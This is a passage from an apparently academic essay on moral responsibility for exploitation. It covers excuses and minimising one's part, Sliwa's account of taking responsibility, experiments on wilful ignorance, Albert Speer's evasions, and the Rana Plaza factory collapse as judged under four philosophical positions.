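The strength of this excuse depends on what the person would lose. The table gives invented monthly figures for a shareholder in a clothing company, a man who employs a carer for his sick mother so that he can go to work, and a worker in a clothing factory.

| Person | Income | How they could refuse | What it would cost | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 8,000 | Sell the shares and buy others that pay slightly less | 100 | About 1% |
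| Son with a carer | 2,000, of which he pays the carer 800 | Dismiss the carer and give up his job | 1,200 | 60% |
| The same son | 2,000 | Keep the carer and pay her 1,100 | 300 | 15% |
| Factory worker | 300 | Leave the factory with no other job to go to | 300 | 100% |

The shareholder can't claim that selling her shares would be too great a burden, although she might still argue that it would do no good. The son has a strong excuse for employing someone, but a much weaker one for paying her only 800. The two excuses are easy to confuse because he can sincerely say that he couldn't manage without her. His excuse is also personal to him. Aragon and Jaggar imagine a woman with a job, children and an ailing parent, whose partner may be busy, uncooperative or absent, and who feels that she has little choice about hiring help. If her partner could do half the work and doesn't, the partner doesn't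 share her excuse.

The worker's case is different because she may not need an excuse. She helps keep the factory running, but taking the best job available does not seem wrong. Saying that she is excused for it implies that she did something wrong.

### The exploited as participants

Jugov and Ypi nevertheless agree with Young that exploited people share the political responsibility to help change the system. They add that this responsibility should vary with how well a person understands what is happening to her.

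| What the person understands | Example | What Jugov and Ypi expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust rules are harming people in her position | A union leader | Expose the rules and organise others against them |
| She suffers an injustice, but she overlooks the rules behind it | A citizen of a poor country who blames only corrupt politicians | Join others in opposing it and look for deeper causes |
| Somebody is treating her badly | A migrant worker who thinks his boss is simply a jerk | Tell other people about it, even if only in a café or pub |
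| Her group suffers an injustice, but she thinks it doesn't affect her | A female academic who believes she has escaped sexism | Compare her experience with other people's |

This gives even people who do not understand the system something they can do, and complaints in a pub may help others notice a pattern. But it asks more of people who already carry the heaviest burden. Jugov and Ypi acknowledge this objection and say that burden and unfairness can outweigh the responsibilities they describe. They expect the most from the union leader because she understands the most, but her employer may also be the most eager to dismiss her.

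They also remark in a footnote that people who fail to see the injustice are "in some way culpably ignorant". This is hard to accept given their own explanation of how oppression distorts what its victims can understand. Benson's enslaved man is a clear counterexample. Their account does not need the remark, since political responsibility was not supposed to require fault.

Some exploited people also profit from the system. Jugov and Ypi call this beneficial compliance and give the example of naturalised immigrants who adopt hostile attitudes towards other immigrants and support parties that want to keep them out. A factory worker who becomes a supervisor and earns a bonus for speeding up the line is in a similar position. The owners may still underpay him, so he has a better excuse than they do, but he can't use the other workers' excuse for what he does to them.

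### Whether profit weakens the excuse

People who gain a lot from exploitation are often the most able to refuse it, but the size of the gain is only a rough guide to this. Suppose one person earns 100 from an exploitative business and could earn 90 elsewhere, while another earns 20 and could earn nothing elsewhere. The first would lose only 10 by leaving, while the second would lose their whole income. What matters is how much each would lose and whether they could live decently without that income.

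The kind of loss matters too. If an employer objects that fair wages would cost him 400 a month, and that 400 is just what he gains by underpaying someone, he is using the gain as an excuse for taking it. He has a better argument if he would lose his home by paying fairly. Thomas Jefferson inherited slaves, wrote that slavery was wrong, and kept most of his slaves while he sank deeper into debt. Freeing them would have cost him a great deal, but much of that was never rightfully his.

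Profit also makes a claim of ignorance less believable, because it gives people a motive not to ask where the money comes from. Aristotle's case shows that profiting doesn't prove they avoided the question. But someone who receives a payment every month has a regular reason to wonder about its source, and often has the time and money to find out.

These excuses can also stop applying. Someone who takes a job with a ruthless company at twenty, because she has debts and a family to support, may have a very good excuse. If she is still there at fifty, with no debts and a large house, her pay from the company has made it possible for her to leave, and she needs a different excuse for staying.

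## Whether playing down one's own part is a further wrong

The woman who is still with the ruthless company at fifty may still say that she took the job because she had debts and a family to support. This was a true excuse at twenty, but if she uses it to explain why she is there now, she is minimising, that is, presenting her own part in a wrong as smaller than the facts support. According to *The Power of Excuses*, a consideration is an excuse only if it really excuses, so a "bad excuse" is not an excuse.

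People can minimise their part without lying. The woman did have debts. An accountant who says "I only kept the books" may be telling the truth, but if the books hid unpaid overtime, he has left out the important part. People also cite facts that are true but irrelevant. Someone who has betrayed a friend's secret can't excuse it by pointing out that she is usually discreet, because the friend wants to know why she told it. Similarly, a factory owner's generosity to his church does not explain why he paid his workers late.

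Denying that one did anything is different again. In an example from the same paper, someone drugs a man, wraps his fingers around a gun and pulls the trigger. The drugged man needs no excuse, because he did not kill anybody. A person who says "I had nothing to do with it" is also denying that they did anything, and being poor, tired or under pressure has no bearing on whether that is true.

### The duties that a wrong creates

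In *Taking Responsibility*, Sliwa explains why minimising matters by asking what changes when somebody does wrong. The wrongdoer acquires duties of repair, such as apologising, explaining, admitting the harm and compensating the victim. The victim gains a right to be angry, and the wrongdoer ought to feel bad. Their relationship may change too, since the wrongdoer can lose any claim to the victim's trust or help. Sliwa calls these changes the "normative footprint" of the wrong. An assault has a much larger footprint than forgetting to take out the rubbish.

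On this account, people take responsibility for a wrong when they accept its footprint. They must know at least roughly what duties they now have and be committed to carrying them out. A true excuse makes the footprint smaller but doesn't remove it.

Sliwa's main example is John, who has promised to watch a nervous friend perform stand-up comedy. He is tired, the night is cold, and he doesn't much like her jokes, so he stays on the couch and texts his apologies. When she later says she is disappointed, he gets angry, tells her it wasn't his fault that he had a hard week, and brings up a past occasion when she let him down. John knows he broke a promise for no good reason, but he argues about how much he owes her when he should be making amends.

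Sliwa thinks making excuses in bad faith like this is a new wrong with its own moral consequences. John already owed his friend an apology for missing the show, and he now owes her another for the quarrel.

By playing down his part, John does something worse than apologise late. A borrower who tells everyone that he never had the money likewise does something worse than repay late, because the lender now has to prove the loan. Suppose the housekeeper writes to the exacting son years later, and he replies that the job was a favour to her and entirely his father's affair. Because of his reply, she now has to defend her own memory of what happened before she can ask for anything.

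The objection is stronger in the case of silence. If the son never answers, he fails in the duties he already had, and it is less clear that he commits a further wrong. Sliwa's account also seems to multiply wrongs, since the son could make excuses for the letter, and then for those excuses. That is tolerable, because one honest apology could cover all of them.

### Taking responsibility and blaming oneself

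Many philosophers would describe taking responsibility more simply, as blaming oneself. According to R. Jay Wallace, a person can hold herself responsible for a wrong just by feeling guilty about it or believing that guilt would be fitting. Elinor Mason thinks taking responsibility involves remorse, and that we can feel remorse only for an act we regard as our own.

John is a counterexample because he feels guilty but does not take responsibility. His guilt makes him lash out. Sliwa concludes that guilt often causes people to take responsibility but isn't the same as taking it, and that guilt can just as easily make them look for a way to stop feeling guilty.

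She also describes people who take responsibility without blaming themselves. Eliza, anxious at a stiff dinner with her parents-in-law, lets a ketchup bottle slip and stains the white tablecloth. She apologises, fetches cloths and hides her amusement. Sara, the head of a Cambridge college, learns that one of its fellows has behaved inappropriately towards a young researcher. She meets the researcher, apologises on behalf of the college and makes sure the disciplinary process runs its course. She feels sympathy and indignation but no guilt, because she did not commit the misconduct.

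Mason can reply that Eliza and Sara take on only liability, a willingness to pay for a bad outcome, and that taking responsibility is deeper and more personal. Sliwa answers that if Sara coolly offered the researcher money and did nothing else, we would say she was trying to make the problem go away. That is a good answer about Sara, who runs the place where the wrong happened, but it is less convincing about the fortunate son, who had no say in his father's household. Butt, for one, asks him to give up what he gained, and if the housekeeper could have only one, she might prefer a cheque to a visit.

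The two accounts also differ about victims who blame themselves. Sliwa imagines a woman who stays on the dance floor after her friends go home. A man assaults her, and she blames herself for her short dress and her drinks. If taking responsibility were just blaming oneself, she would have taken responsibility for the assault. Sliwa says she can't, however guilty she feels, because she did no wrong and so has no footprint to accept. The footprint belongs to the man, and people who blame her help him avoid it. By the same reasoning, a housekeeper who is ashamed of accepting such poor terms has nothing to apologise for.

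Sliwa's most disputable case, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a driver who is sober, alert and within the speed limit when he injures a child who runs into the road. Sliwa thinks he has done a wrong, because we have a duty not to injure people, not merely a duty to be careful. His bad luck excuses him from consuming guilt but not from visiting the family. Someone who denies that he did wrong can still think he ought to visit. David Enoch suggests that the driver should choose to take on a duty to apologise, much as people take on duties by promising. Sliwa objects that if the driver shrugs and drives off, we condemn him for not apologising, not for failing to take on a duty to apologise.

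### Owning only one's own part

Sliwa extends the account to people who have done nothing wrong. A wrong also affects the wrongdoer's colleagues and family, and anyone who gained from it. These people take responsibility by accepting their own new duties rather than taking over the wrongdoer's.

Her example is a teenager who vandalises a neighbour's garage door. If his father apologises, pays for the damage and expects nothing of him, the father is shielding the boy. The father's own duty is to get the boy to face the neighbour, perhaps lending him the money for the cleaning.

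The fortunate son does not have the authority over his father that parents have over their children. Sliwa briefly mentions that the wrongdoing of a friend or spouse can oblige us to talk sense into them or to show solidarity with the victim, and that beneficiaries may have to repair things because they benefited. So once the fortunate son learns where his money came from, he can admit to the housekeeper that he has it, return it, and tell his father what he thinks. He can't apologise in his father's place. If he paid her quietly on condition that she never raised the matter again, he would be acting like the parent who bails out the teenager.

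### Ways of avoiding responsibility

People often avoid responsibility without arguing with anyone. Young's *Responsibility for Justice* lists four ways people avoid responsibility for structural injustice, each of which usually starts from something true.

| Way of avoiding responsibility | Everyday example | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the system as natural | A shopper says that clothes have always come from wherever people are poorest, and always will | No single shopper sets the wages | Wages are not like the weather, because people set them and sometimes raise them |
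| Denying any connection | A man says he has never heard of the firm that employed the women who sewed his shirt | He has no contract with them | He relied on their work when he bought it |
| Pleading immediate demands | A father says that his first duty is to his own children | His children do have a special claim on him | He has some time and money left over |
| Saying it is not one's job | An office worker says that governments have inspectors for this sort of thing | Governments have more power than she has | Governments often act only after people press them |

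Sandra Bartky, a friend of Young's, was more interested in how people hide things from themselves. Aragon and Jaggar describe her study of "nice" white people who believe they have no racial prejudice and become upset, often angry, when told they bear some responsibility for it. The forms of denial Bartky identifies include culpable ignorance and self-deception. A manager who hires cleaners through an agency and leaves its report on their pay unopened is culpably ignorant. A couple who tell their guests that the nanny is "one of the family" and avoid thinking about why she eats after everybody else are deceiving themselves.

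Some people overlook their connection to an injustice without avoiding it. In *Power and Responsibility*, Schiff distinguishes bad faith, in which people deceive themselves about their connection, from thoughtlessness and what Schiff calls misrecognition. A thoughtless person buys a shirt without considering that somebody made it. People who misrecognise the situation can't see their connection because they see the social world as a natural fact. Schiff adds that they may then describe differences of power as differences of luck or hard work. Thoughtless people can be careless, but they are not yet playing down their part, because they haven't considered that they have one.

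People can also make their own part look smaller by making the victim's look larger. *Reconceiving Responsibility* (Godoy, 2013), a review of Young's book, explains Young's criticism of American debates about poverty from the 1980s onwards. Writers such as Charles Murray and Lawrence Mead discussed the choices of poor people at length, and Young thought this assumed that everybody else was already doing what they should. Similarly, an employer who complains that his staff waste their wages may be right about some of them, but he is drawing attention away from what he pays them.

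### Experiments on excuses

Economists and psychologists have studied several of these habits in the laboratory. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two payments for themselves and a stranger. Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74 per cent chose B.

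In another version, she could see that A paid her $6 and B paid her $5, but the screen hid what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both of them. She could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent of participants did not. When the payments were in fact the same as before, only 38 per cent chose B.

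Many of those who chose B in the open version were therefore probably unwilling to be *seen*, perhaps only by themselves, taking $6 at a stranger's expense, rather than devoted to fairness. These percentages are rough, because only 19 people chose in the open version and 32 in the hidden one.

Later research supports the main finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. When people could avoid it, the share who acted generously was 15.6 percentage points lower than when the experimenters told them. People who chose to find out were about seven percentage points more likely to act generously than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that those who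 look are already more inclined to be generous. Vu and colleagues think that some people avoid the information so that they can be selfish and still think well of themselves.

Some people who don't click are presumably bored or in a hurry. A shopper also has much less information than a participant with one button in front of her, so 40 per cent may be a poor guide to how many shoppers avoid the facts on purpose.

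In *Sweatshop Labor Is Wrong Unless the Shoes Are Cute*, Paharia, Vohs and Deshpandé (2013) studied people who did have the facts. Participants considered products made in sweatshops and said how far they agreed with economic defences of sweatshops, such as the claim that these factories are the only realistic source of income for workers in poor countries. They agreed more when the product was more desirable. The effect was weaker when they could compare a sweatshop product side by side with one not made in a sweatshop.

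How attractive a pair of shoes is has no bearing on whether poor workers have other sources of income. The defence may still be true, and earlier sections gave reasons to take it seriously. But a person who finds it convincing only when she wants the shoes is not relying on evidence. She could ask herself whether she would accept the same argument about an ugly pair.

The excuse that somebody else did it also works surprisingly well. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. One player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the chooser and one other player and 1 point each to the remaining two. The chooser could instead hand the decision to the other player who stood to get 9. Afterwards, the two players who stood to get only 1 could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

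When the chooser picked the unfair split, the victims punished the chooser. When the chooser delegated and the other player picked it, the victims mostly punished that player and punished the chooser only lightly. They did this even though the other player stood to gain 4 points from being unfair, which made delegating an obvious way to get the same result. Choosers delegated much more often when the victims could punish them than when they couldn't.

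The victims may have been right to blame the delegate more, since the delegate could have chosen the fair split. It is harder to see why the chooser should be blamed so little. The exacting son did much the same as the chooser when he told his father to cut costs and said he didn't care how. So does a retailer that sets a price no honest supplier could meet and leaves the supplier to decide whom to underpay. Godoy recalls that after the Deepwater oil spill of 2010, BP, Transocean and Halliburton each blamed the others. Even if each was right that the others had a part in the spill, that did not reduce its own.

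### When a modest claim is accurate

People who say their part was small are sometimes right. A receptionist at a clothing firm may have had no influence over its suppliers, and a single shopper usually has very little. They play down their part only if they claim it was smaller than it was, for example if the shopper says that her tiny effect means she has no connection with the workers at all.

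In *Taking Responsibility, Defensiveness, and the Blame Game*, Hieronymi (2022) replies to Sliwa, who treats offering an excuse as negotiating over a wrong's footprint and thinks that people who have taken responsibility regard its size as settled. Hieronymi asks why someone could not accept the whole footprint and still point out how large it is. If I knock over your vase and it turns out not to have broken, I should tell you. Even a person who defends himself grudgingly, admitting to exactly what he did and no more, has not refused to own what he did.

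Hieronymi thinks that *making up* excuses is incompatible with taking responsibility. Some people who do this, like John, suspect that they owe more than they admit. Others don't care what they owe and want the smallest version of their part that people will accept. Someone who sincerely believes his own version isn't making up excuses, but Hieronymi thinks that he often fails to take responsibility too if he has decided in advance not to reconsider it. She is more hesitant about this case because people should sometimes hold firm about what they know they did not do.

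The conversation can be cooperative or a power struggle. In a cooperative one, both sides are honest about what happened and how it affected them, and they may discover things that neither knew at the start. Hieronymi even suggests that the exact size of the footprint may not be settled until they have talked. In a power struggle, one side tries to win by getting the other person to yield, whether or not she is convinced.

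This matters a great deal when one party depends on the other. If the old man can dismiss his housekeeper tomorrow and asks whether she has been happy in his house, she will probably say yes. He may then sincerely tell his son that they have talked it over and she has no complaints. Her answer is almost no evidence that she has been happy, yet he has used it to make his part look smaller. He would learn more by asking someone who no longer works for him.

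Demands for confession can also be unfair. If a clothing company made all its staff sign a statement that they had exploited the workers in its factories, the receptionist would be confessing to something she did not do, and the buyers who set the prices could use the shared confession to obscure their own part. Arendt made this complaint about confessions of collective guilt, and thought it as much a mistake to feel guilty without having done anything in particular as to feel innocent when one is guilty.

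Hieronymi notes that people in abusive or unhealthy relationships may need to protect themselves from taking on too much. Other people accept tasks to avoid facing their own failure. A director may be doing this if they respond to a report on unpaid wages by announcing a large charitable fund and never say who decided not to pay the wages.

Eagerness to take responsibility can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Godoy mentions the International Labour Organization's 1990s ban on child labour in farms and textile factories. Many children lost their income overnight, and some ended up in sex work or more dangerous workplaces. Godoy concludes that outsiders should not decide alone what they are responsible for or what to do about it.

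Still, we don't always have to measure each person's share of blame exactly. In a children's book that Hieronymi discusses, some young bears break a vase and a window, and each blames another. A parent tells them there is enough blame to go round and sets them all to cleaning up. Some readers complained that no bear had to admit what it did. Hieronymi sides with the parent, which seems right for a vase. It would be a poor way to deal with a factory, where the owner and the cleaner might share the work of repair while the owner kept the profits. But Bartky argued that worrying over *degrees* of complicity can itself become a form of evasion.

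### When it adds to the blame

Suppose the exacting son tells himself that the housekeeper was lucky to get the job, and that he never says so to anyone or acts on the thought. This doesn't make him more to blame for what he did years ago, but it may be evidence of how much he was to blame all along. On the invented figures used earlier for Lepora and Goodin's formula, he scored 0.28 if he was indifferent to where the savings came from and 0.68 if he had hoped that his father would find somebody desperate. If he now lets slip that desperate people make the best servants, we have a reason to think that 0.68 was the right score from the start. But the remark might be misleading evidence if he has merely grown bitter since.

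Playing down his part adds to his blame when it affects other people. It may hurt the housekeeper, delay what he owes her, or shift blame to someone who deserves less of it. If she still works in the house, it may also reassure his father and help the arrangement continue, which would make it a further contribution to the exploitation.

Minimising can also come before a wrong. The participants who did not press the button gave themselves an excuse in advance, and people who could do this behaved worse on average. A buyer does something similar when he avoids asking about wages because he would then have to pay more. He is to blame for the low price because he arranged not to know what it would do, and philosophers who discuss affected ignorance would say much the same. It would be odd to excuse the price because of his ignorance and then count that ignorance as a separate offence.

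The fortunate son is the clearest case in which all the blame is new, because he was blameless at first. Suppose his father underpaid the housekeeper by 400 a month for two years and sent him the savings, 9,600 in total. When the son learns this, he tells her he received "a few hundred" and gives her 500. He has lied to her and knowingly kept 9,100 that came from underpaying her. Someone who rejects the beneficiary pays principle could deny that he owes her the money but still blame him for the lie.

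Self-deception is harder to judge. The couple with the nanny half believe that she is one of the family, so they don't seem to be acting in bad faith in quite the way John is. They are probably less to blame than people who know they are lying, until she tells them that she would like to eat dinner too. If they respond by telling her how fond of her they are, they can no longer say that they hadn't noticed.

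People who merely take part in an unjust system, in Young's sense, are not to blame for it, so at first they have no guilt to play down. But if Nussbaum is right that they eventually become guilty by never doing anything about it, most of them will become guilty through the four ways of avoiding responsibility.

### Albert Speer

Albert Speer was Hitler's architect and, from 1942, his armaments minister. His factories depended on forced labour. In 1946 he told the Nuremberg court that he shared responsibility for the regime's actions as a member of its leadership, but he denied knowing about the murder of the Jews. The judges sentenced him to twenty years in prison. They sentenced to death Fritz Sauckel, who had rounded up foreign workers to meet Speer's demands.

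After his release in 1966, Speer wrote best-selling memoirs. In them he said that a friend had warned him in 1944 never to visit a certain concentration camp, and that he had not asked the friend, Himmler or Hitler what was happening there. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Daring to Judge* (2018) quotes Stanley Cohen, who once talked with Speer about this "deliberate blindness". Cohen could make no sense of it. Speer had worked so closely with Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels that Cohen thought he must have known what was going on.

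Later evidence supports Cohen. In October 1943, Himmler told a meeting of party leaders at Posen that the regime was killing all the Jews. Speer had spoken there earlier that day, and for years he insisted that he had left before Himmler's speech. In a private letter of 1971, which came to light in 2007, he wrote that he had been present for it. His ministry had also approved building materials for enlarging Auschwitz. Speer gave the German federal archive a copy of his office's wartime chronicle from which an old colleague had removed passages about driving Jews out of their Berlin flats. The historian Matthias Schmidt exposed the cuts in the 1980s.

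Speer therefore accepted the kind of responsibility that Sara accepted for her college, that of a person in charge of a place where others had done terrible things. But he had also done some of those things himself, and he used this kind of responsibility to avoid responsibility for his own acts. On Sliwa's account he failed to take responsibility, because he owed his victims an admission of what he himself knew and did.

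Albert Speer had a strong motive to lie in 1946, when he could have been hanged for telling the truth. Fear of execution may count somewhat in his favour, but it can't excuse letting Sauckel take more than his share of the blame. It is a much weaker excuse for what Speer published as a free man. In 1977 he went further and wrote that his main guilt lay in having tacitly accepted the persecution and murder of millions of Jews. His biographer Gitta Sereny thought that if he had said this at Nuremberg, the court would have hanged him.

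If Speer had denied everything, fewer people would have believed him. By confessing to general responsibility, he gained a reputation as the Nazi who was sorry, and many readers then believed his claims of ignorance.

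## The positions applied to the Rana Plaza garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the eight-storey Rana Plaza building collapsed in Savar, an industrial area outside Dhaka, Bangladesh. It contained shops, a bank and several factories that sewed clothes for European and North American companies. The collapse was the deadliest disaster in the history of the garment industry. Many other people had gained from the work done in the factories, some without having heard of the building, so it is a good case for comparing the four positions.

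### The warning and the order to return

Cracks appeared in the building on 23 April. An engineer who inspected the cracks thought the building unsafe, and the bank sent its staff home. Sohel Rana, who ran the building and was a local leader in the governing party's youth wing, told reporters there was no danger. According to the Bangladeshi state news agency's *Rana Plaza murder trial drags on for 13 years over witness absence* (BSS, 2026), bosses allegedly forced the garment workers to return the next morning. Some survivors said managers had threatened to withhold a month's pay. The building fell shortly after somebody switched on the generators.

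Estimates of the number of people inside the building range from about 3,000 to the 5,000 given in The Asian Age's *Rana Plaza tragedy* (2026). Court papers list 1,136 deaths, though the true figure may be slightly higher. About 2,500 people were injured. A government inquiry found that Rana had permission for only five storeys and had added the rest illegally. The builders had used poor materials on marshy ground, and the factories' heavy machines added to the danger.

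### The brands and the compensation fund

Campaigners identified 29 brands with recent or current orders at the Rana Plaza factories. Companies that had bought from them included Primark, Benetton, Bonmarché and Loblaw, the Canadian owner of Joe Fresh. Benetton denied any connection until people found its labels in the rubble, then explained that one of its suppliers had subcontracted an order. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories, but they had checked working conditions, not the building's structure.

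In November 2013 the government, employers, unions, campaigners and a few brands agreed on a scheme to compensate the injured and the families of the dead for lost income and medical costs. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, chaired it and opened a trust fund. Contributions were voluntary and open to any company, whether or not it had bought from Rana Plaza. The fund reached its $30 million target in June 2015, more than two years after the collapse. That averages roughly $10,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 claims.

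Benetton asked the accountants PwC to calculate its fair share of the compensation fund, doubled that figure, and gave $1.1 million. Primark paid much more, mostly directly to workers at its own supplier and their families. All contributions to the fund were donations, so no company had to say whether it was paying because it was at fault, because it had profited, or out of kindness.

Survivors who lost limbs and families who lost their main earner still say they have not received proper compensation, as bdnews24 reported in *Thirteen years on, survivors, families of Rana Plaza victims remain without justice* (2026).

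### The safety accord

Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unlike earlier codes of conduct, it was legally binding. Independent engineers inspected the factories, brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and workers could refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million. Several American companies, including Walmart and Gap, preferred their own scheme, which ended in 2018.

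A wider International Accord has since replaced the original accord. Lawler (2026), in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*, reported in September that it had reached its highest number of signatories. In its anniversary statement, *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026), the International Accord organisation credits the scheme with safety improvements at more than 2,000 Bangladeshi factories but admits that hundreds have not finished their repairs. It also mentions a fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district that killed at least 16 people because the exits were locked. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate the renewal of the Bangladesh agreement, which expires on 31 December 2026.

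### The courts

Prosecutors charged 41 people with murder, and the trial began in 2016. In April, Bappi (2026) reported in *13 years on, justice yet to be served* that the court had heard only 145 of 594 witnesses. The survivors came to testify, but many other witnesses did not, and the judge issued warrants for 50 of them. Rana was the only defendant in custody. In a separate case about breaches of the building code, none of the 135 witnesses had testified.

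A third case concerns corruption in the building's construction. The judge was due to give his verdict on 1 September 2026 but instead ordered fresh arguments for October, according to BSS's *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026). Investigators had at first left Rana out of the case because the building was in his father's name.

Courts have convicted Rana of failing to declare his wealth, and his mother of acquiring wealth she could not explain. Her sentence included the confiscation of assets worth nearly 70 million taka. But no case over the collapse itself has reached a final verdict, according to a Bangladeshi legal aid trust cited in The Daily Star's *Ensure justice for Rana Plaza victims*.

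### Four people who gained

Suppose that the building's owner did everything the prosecutors accuse Rana of, which Rana denies. The other three people in this comparison are invented.

- A buyer for a foreign brand ordered shirts from one of the factories at the lowest price he could get, and earned a bonus for it. He knew that the factory had passed an audit, and never asked about the building.
- A saver has $40,000 in a pension fund that holds some of the brand's shares. She has never looked at the list of what it owns.
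- A shopper bought one of the shirts for $14 because it was cheap and she liked the colour.

| Who gained | Only a person's own wrongdoing counts | Benefiting creates a duty | Knowing involvement is complicity | Everyone in the system shares responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | To blame. Owes compensation and may deserve punishment | Also owes the rent from the illegal floors, even without a conviction | To blame as a main wrongdoer. Owes compensation and an apology | To blame, but his conviction clears nobody else |
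| Buyer | To blame for what he failed to ask and for the terms he demanded. Owes amends for that | Owes the part of his bonus that came at the workers' expense | To blame for contributing. Owes compensation even if he had no bonus | Probably not to blame. Has a large duty to help change how his firm buys |
| Saver | Not to blame. Owes nothing in particular | Not to blame unless she keeps the gain after learning of it. Owes a few cents | Not to blame while she knows nothing | Not to blame. Should act with other members of the fund |
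| Shopper | Not to blame unless she knew and could have helped | Owes what she saved, once she learns of it | Slightly to blame if she knew | Not to blame. Should join others in pressing for change |

All four positions blame the owner. Young thought the usual way of finding culprits was right for people like him, but she would add that the trade that filled his building with tenants would continue without him. The positions disagree mainly about money. If he went free because too few witnesses came to court, the beneficiary pays principle would still require him to give up the rent. It would also apply to an innocent relative who had lived on the rent, once that relative knew where it came from.

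The positions disagree most about the buyer. He could not have known about cracks that appeared the day before, so nobody can blame him for the order to return to work. But he could easily have known that such buildings were dangerous. A sweater factory in Savar had collapsed in 2005, killing 64 people, and a fire at the Tazreen factory, also near Dhaka, had killed more than 110 in November 2012. Lewis's better rule about ignorance and Lepora and Goodin's "should have known" would therefore both count against him. He could reply, perhaps correctly, that another buyer would have accepted the same price, but he still chose to accept it.

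On Malmqvist and Szigeti's view, he and the factory manager may have exploited the workers jointly if they worked out the price together from a wage bill that both knew to be very low, and each relied on the other to keep to it. He would then owe an apology for the low pay as well as for his own part in it. But he and the manager had no such shared plan to send people into a cracked building.

Young is the most lenient, since she thought it reasonable for retail executives to resent blame. Her verdict is the least convincing in the table, because the buyer acted voluntarily, knew enough, and could have asked for a safer factory, which meets her own conditions for holding someone liable. McKeown's harsher judgement of powerful companies fits him better, though a junior buyer has less power than the firm.

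The saver gains very little. Suppose that $40 of her pension, one thousandth of the total, is invested in the brand, that this earns $2 a year, and that a tenth of the brand's profit comes from underpaying workers. She then gains 20 cents a year from the underpayment. Butt would say she should give it up once she knows, and Lewis would say she owes nothing special. Nobody would think worse of her for overlooking so small a sum. But her fund may hold millions of dollars' worth of the same shares, so she has more reason to think about what its managers do.

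The shopper's gain is also small. In 2013 the consultancy O'Rourke Group estimated that a $14 polo shirt made in Bangladesh contained about 12 cents of factory labour. If fair pay would have doubled that, she saved at most 12 cents, and perhaps nothing if the brand or the factory kept the difference. Over a million such shirts, the difference would be $120,000, a significant sum for the people who sewed them. If she had read about the Tazreen fire, Lepora and Goodin would blame her very slightly and Young would not blame her at all. A more practical difference is that paying 12 cents would settle her debt as a beneficiary, while on Young's view no payment could fulfil her responsibility.

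Together, these gains might not have covered the victims' losses. Butt doesn't ask innocent beneficiaries to pay more than they gained, so most of the compensation has to come from people and companies that did wrong, or from the public.

### Whether a better job can wrong someone

The buyer might say that the workers were lucky to have his orders. The minimum wage for garment workers in 2013 was 3,000 taka a month, about $38, but they had applied for those jobs and many others wanted them. This is the mutual-benefit defence of sweatshops. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

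1. Employing someone who agrees and gains is not morally worse than not employing them.
2. The company was free not to employ them.
3. Anything that is no worse than a permissible choice is itself permissible.
4. So it is permissible to employ people on any terms that they accept and gain from.

The first step is the non-worseness claim, which Wertheimer named and Zwolinski has used most fully to defend sweatshops. Zwolinski adds that a worker's choice of a factory job is good evidence that she prefers it to her other options. Outsiders who close the factory, through a boycott or rules it cannot afford, take away her best option.

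The defence has little force for the events of 24 April. The workers had agreed to sew clothes, not to enter a building that an engineer had called unsafe. If managers threatened to withhold pay that the workers had already earned, they threatened to do wrong, so the order was coercive even on Ferguson's narrow definition. A defender could argue instead that the job as a whole was worth taking despite its risks. About four million people worked in the industry, so the chance that any one of them would die at Rana Plaza was about 1 in 3,500, and other work in Bangladesh is dangerous too. But this would show at most that a reasonable person might take the job, not that anyone could treat her carelessly once she had it.

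The argument is much stronger when it is about pay, although, as with the hiker and the antidote, the fact that both sides gain does not make the terms fair. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, objects mainly to the second step, that a company may leave poor people alone. Barnes argues that we accept this step because we assume the company owes them very little, and that this minimalist view of responsibility ignores the injustice that made the workers so cheap to hire. Even if the deal itself were permissible, there would still be a duty to do something about that injustice.

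Berkey takes this further in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019). He accepts the first step, but thinks that companies which benefit from global structural injustice have a duty to benefit the people it harms. Such a company isn't free to walk away, and when it employs people on poor terms it gives them less than it owes. This is a clever reply because it doesn't dispute the intuitive part of the defence. Zwolinski would deny this duty, so the disagreement is then about whether gaining from injustice creates one, the question that Butt and his critics argued about.

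In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci imagines an owner who pays a worker too little to live on, although he could pay more and still make a profit, and the job is the worker's best option. Faraci defends the view that the owner wrongs the worker and that other people may still have good reason not to prevent the deal. If that is right, Zwolinski's warning about boycotts could be correct without clearing the buyer of wrongdoing, since the buyer can improve the terms, while boycotters may only be able to end the deal.

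### What the workers are owed

Compensation normally restores people to the position they were in before the wrong. Malmqvist and Szigeti point out in *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* that this would make a sweatshop worker worse off, because she had no job before. They conclude that exploiters must benefit workers further, even though the workers have already benefited, by raising wages and improving conditions. They argue that exploiters must also reduce the vulnerability they took advantage of, for example by protecting workers' efforts to form a union.

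On Malmqvist and Szigeti's account, the manufacturer might change the employment contracts and carry out the safety measures, while the multinational company that buys from it provides money and advice. The accord works in much the same way. Factories make the repairs, and brands must ensure the factories can pay for them. In reply to a reader who suggested a guaranteed income instead, Malmqvist agreed that giving people better alternatives would prevent much exploitation, but he thought remedies would still be needed wherever prevention failed.

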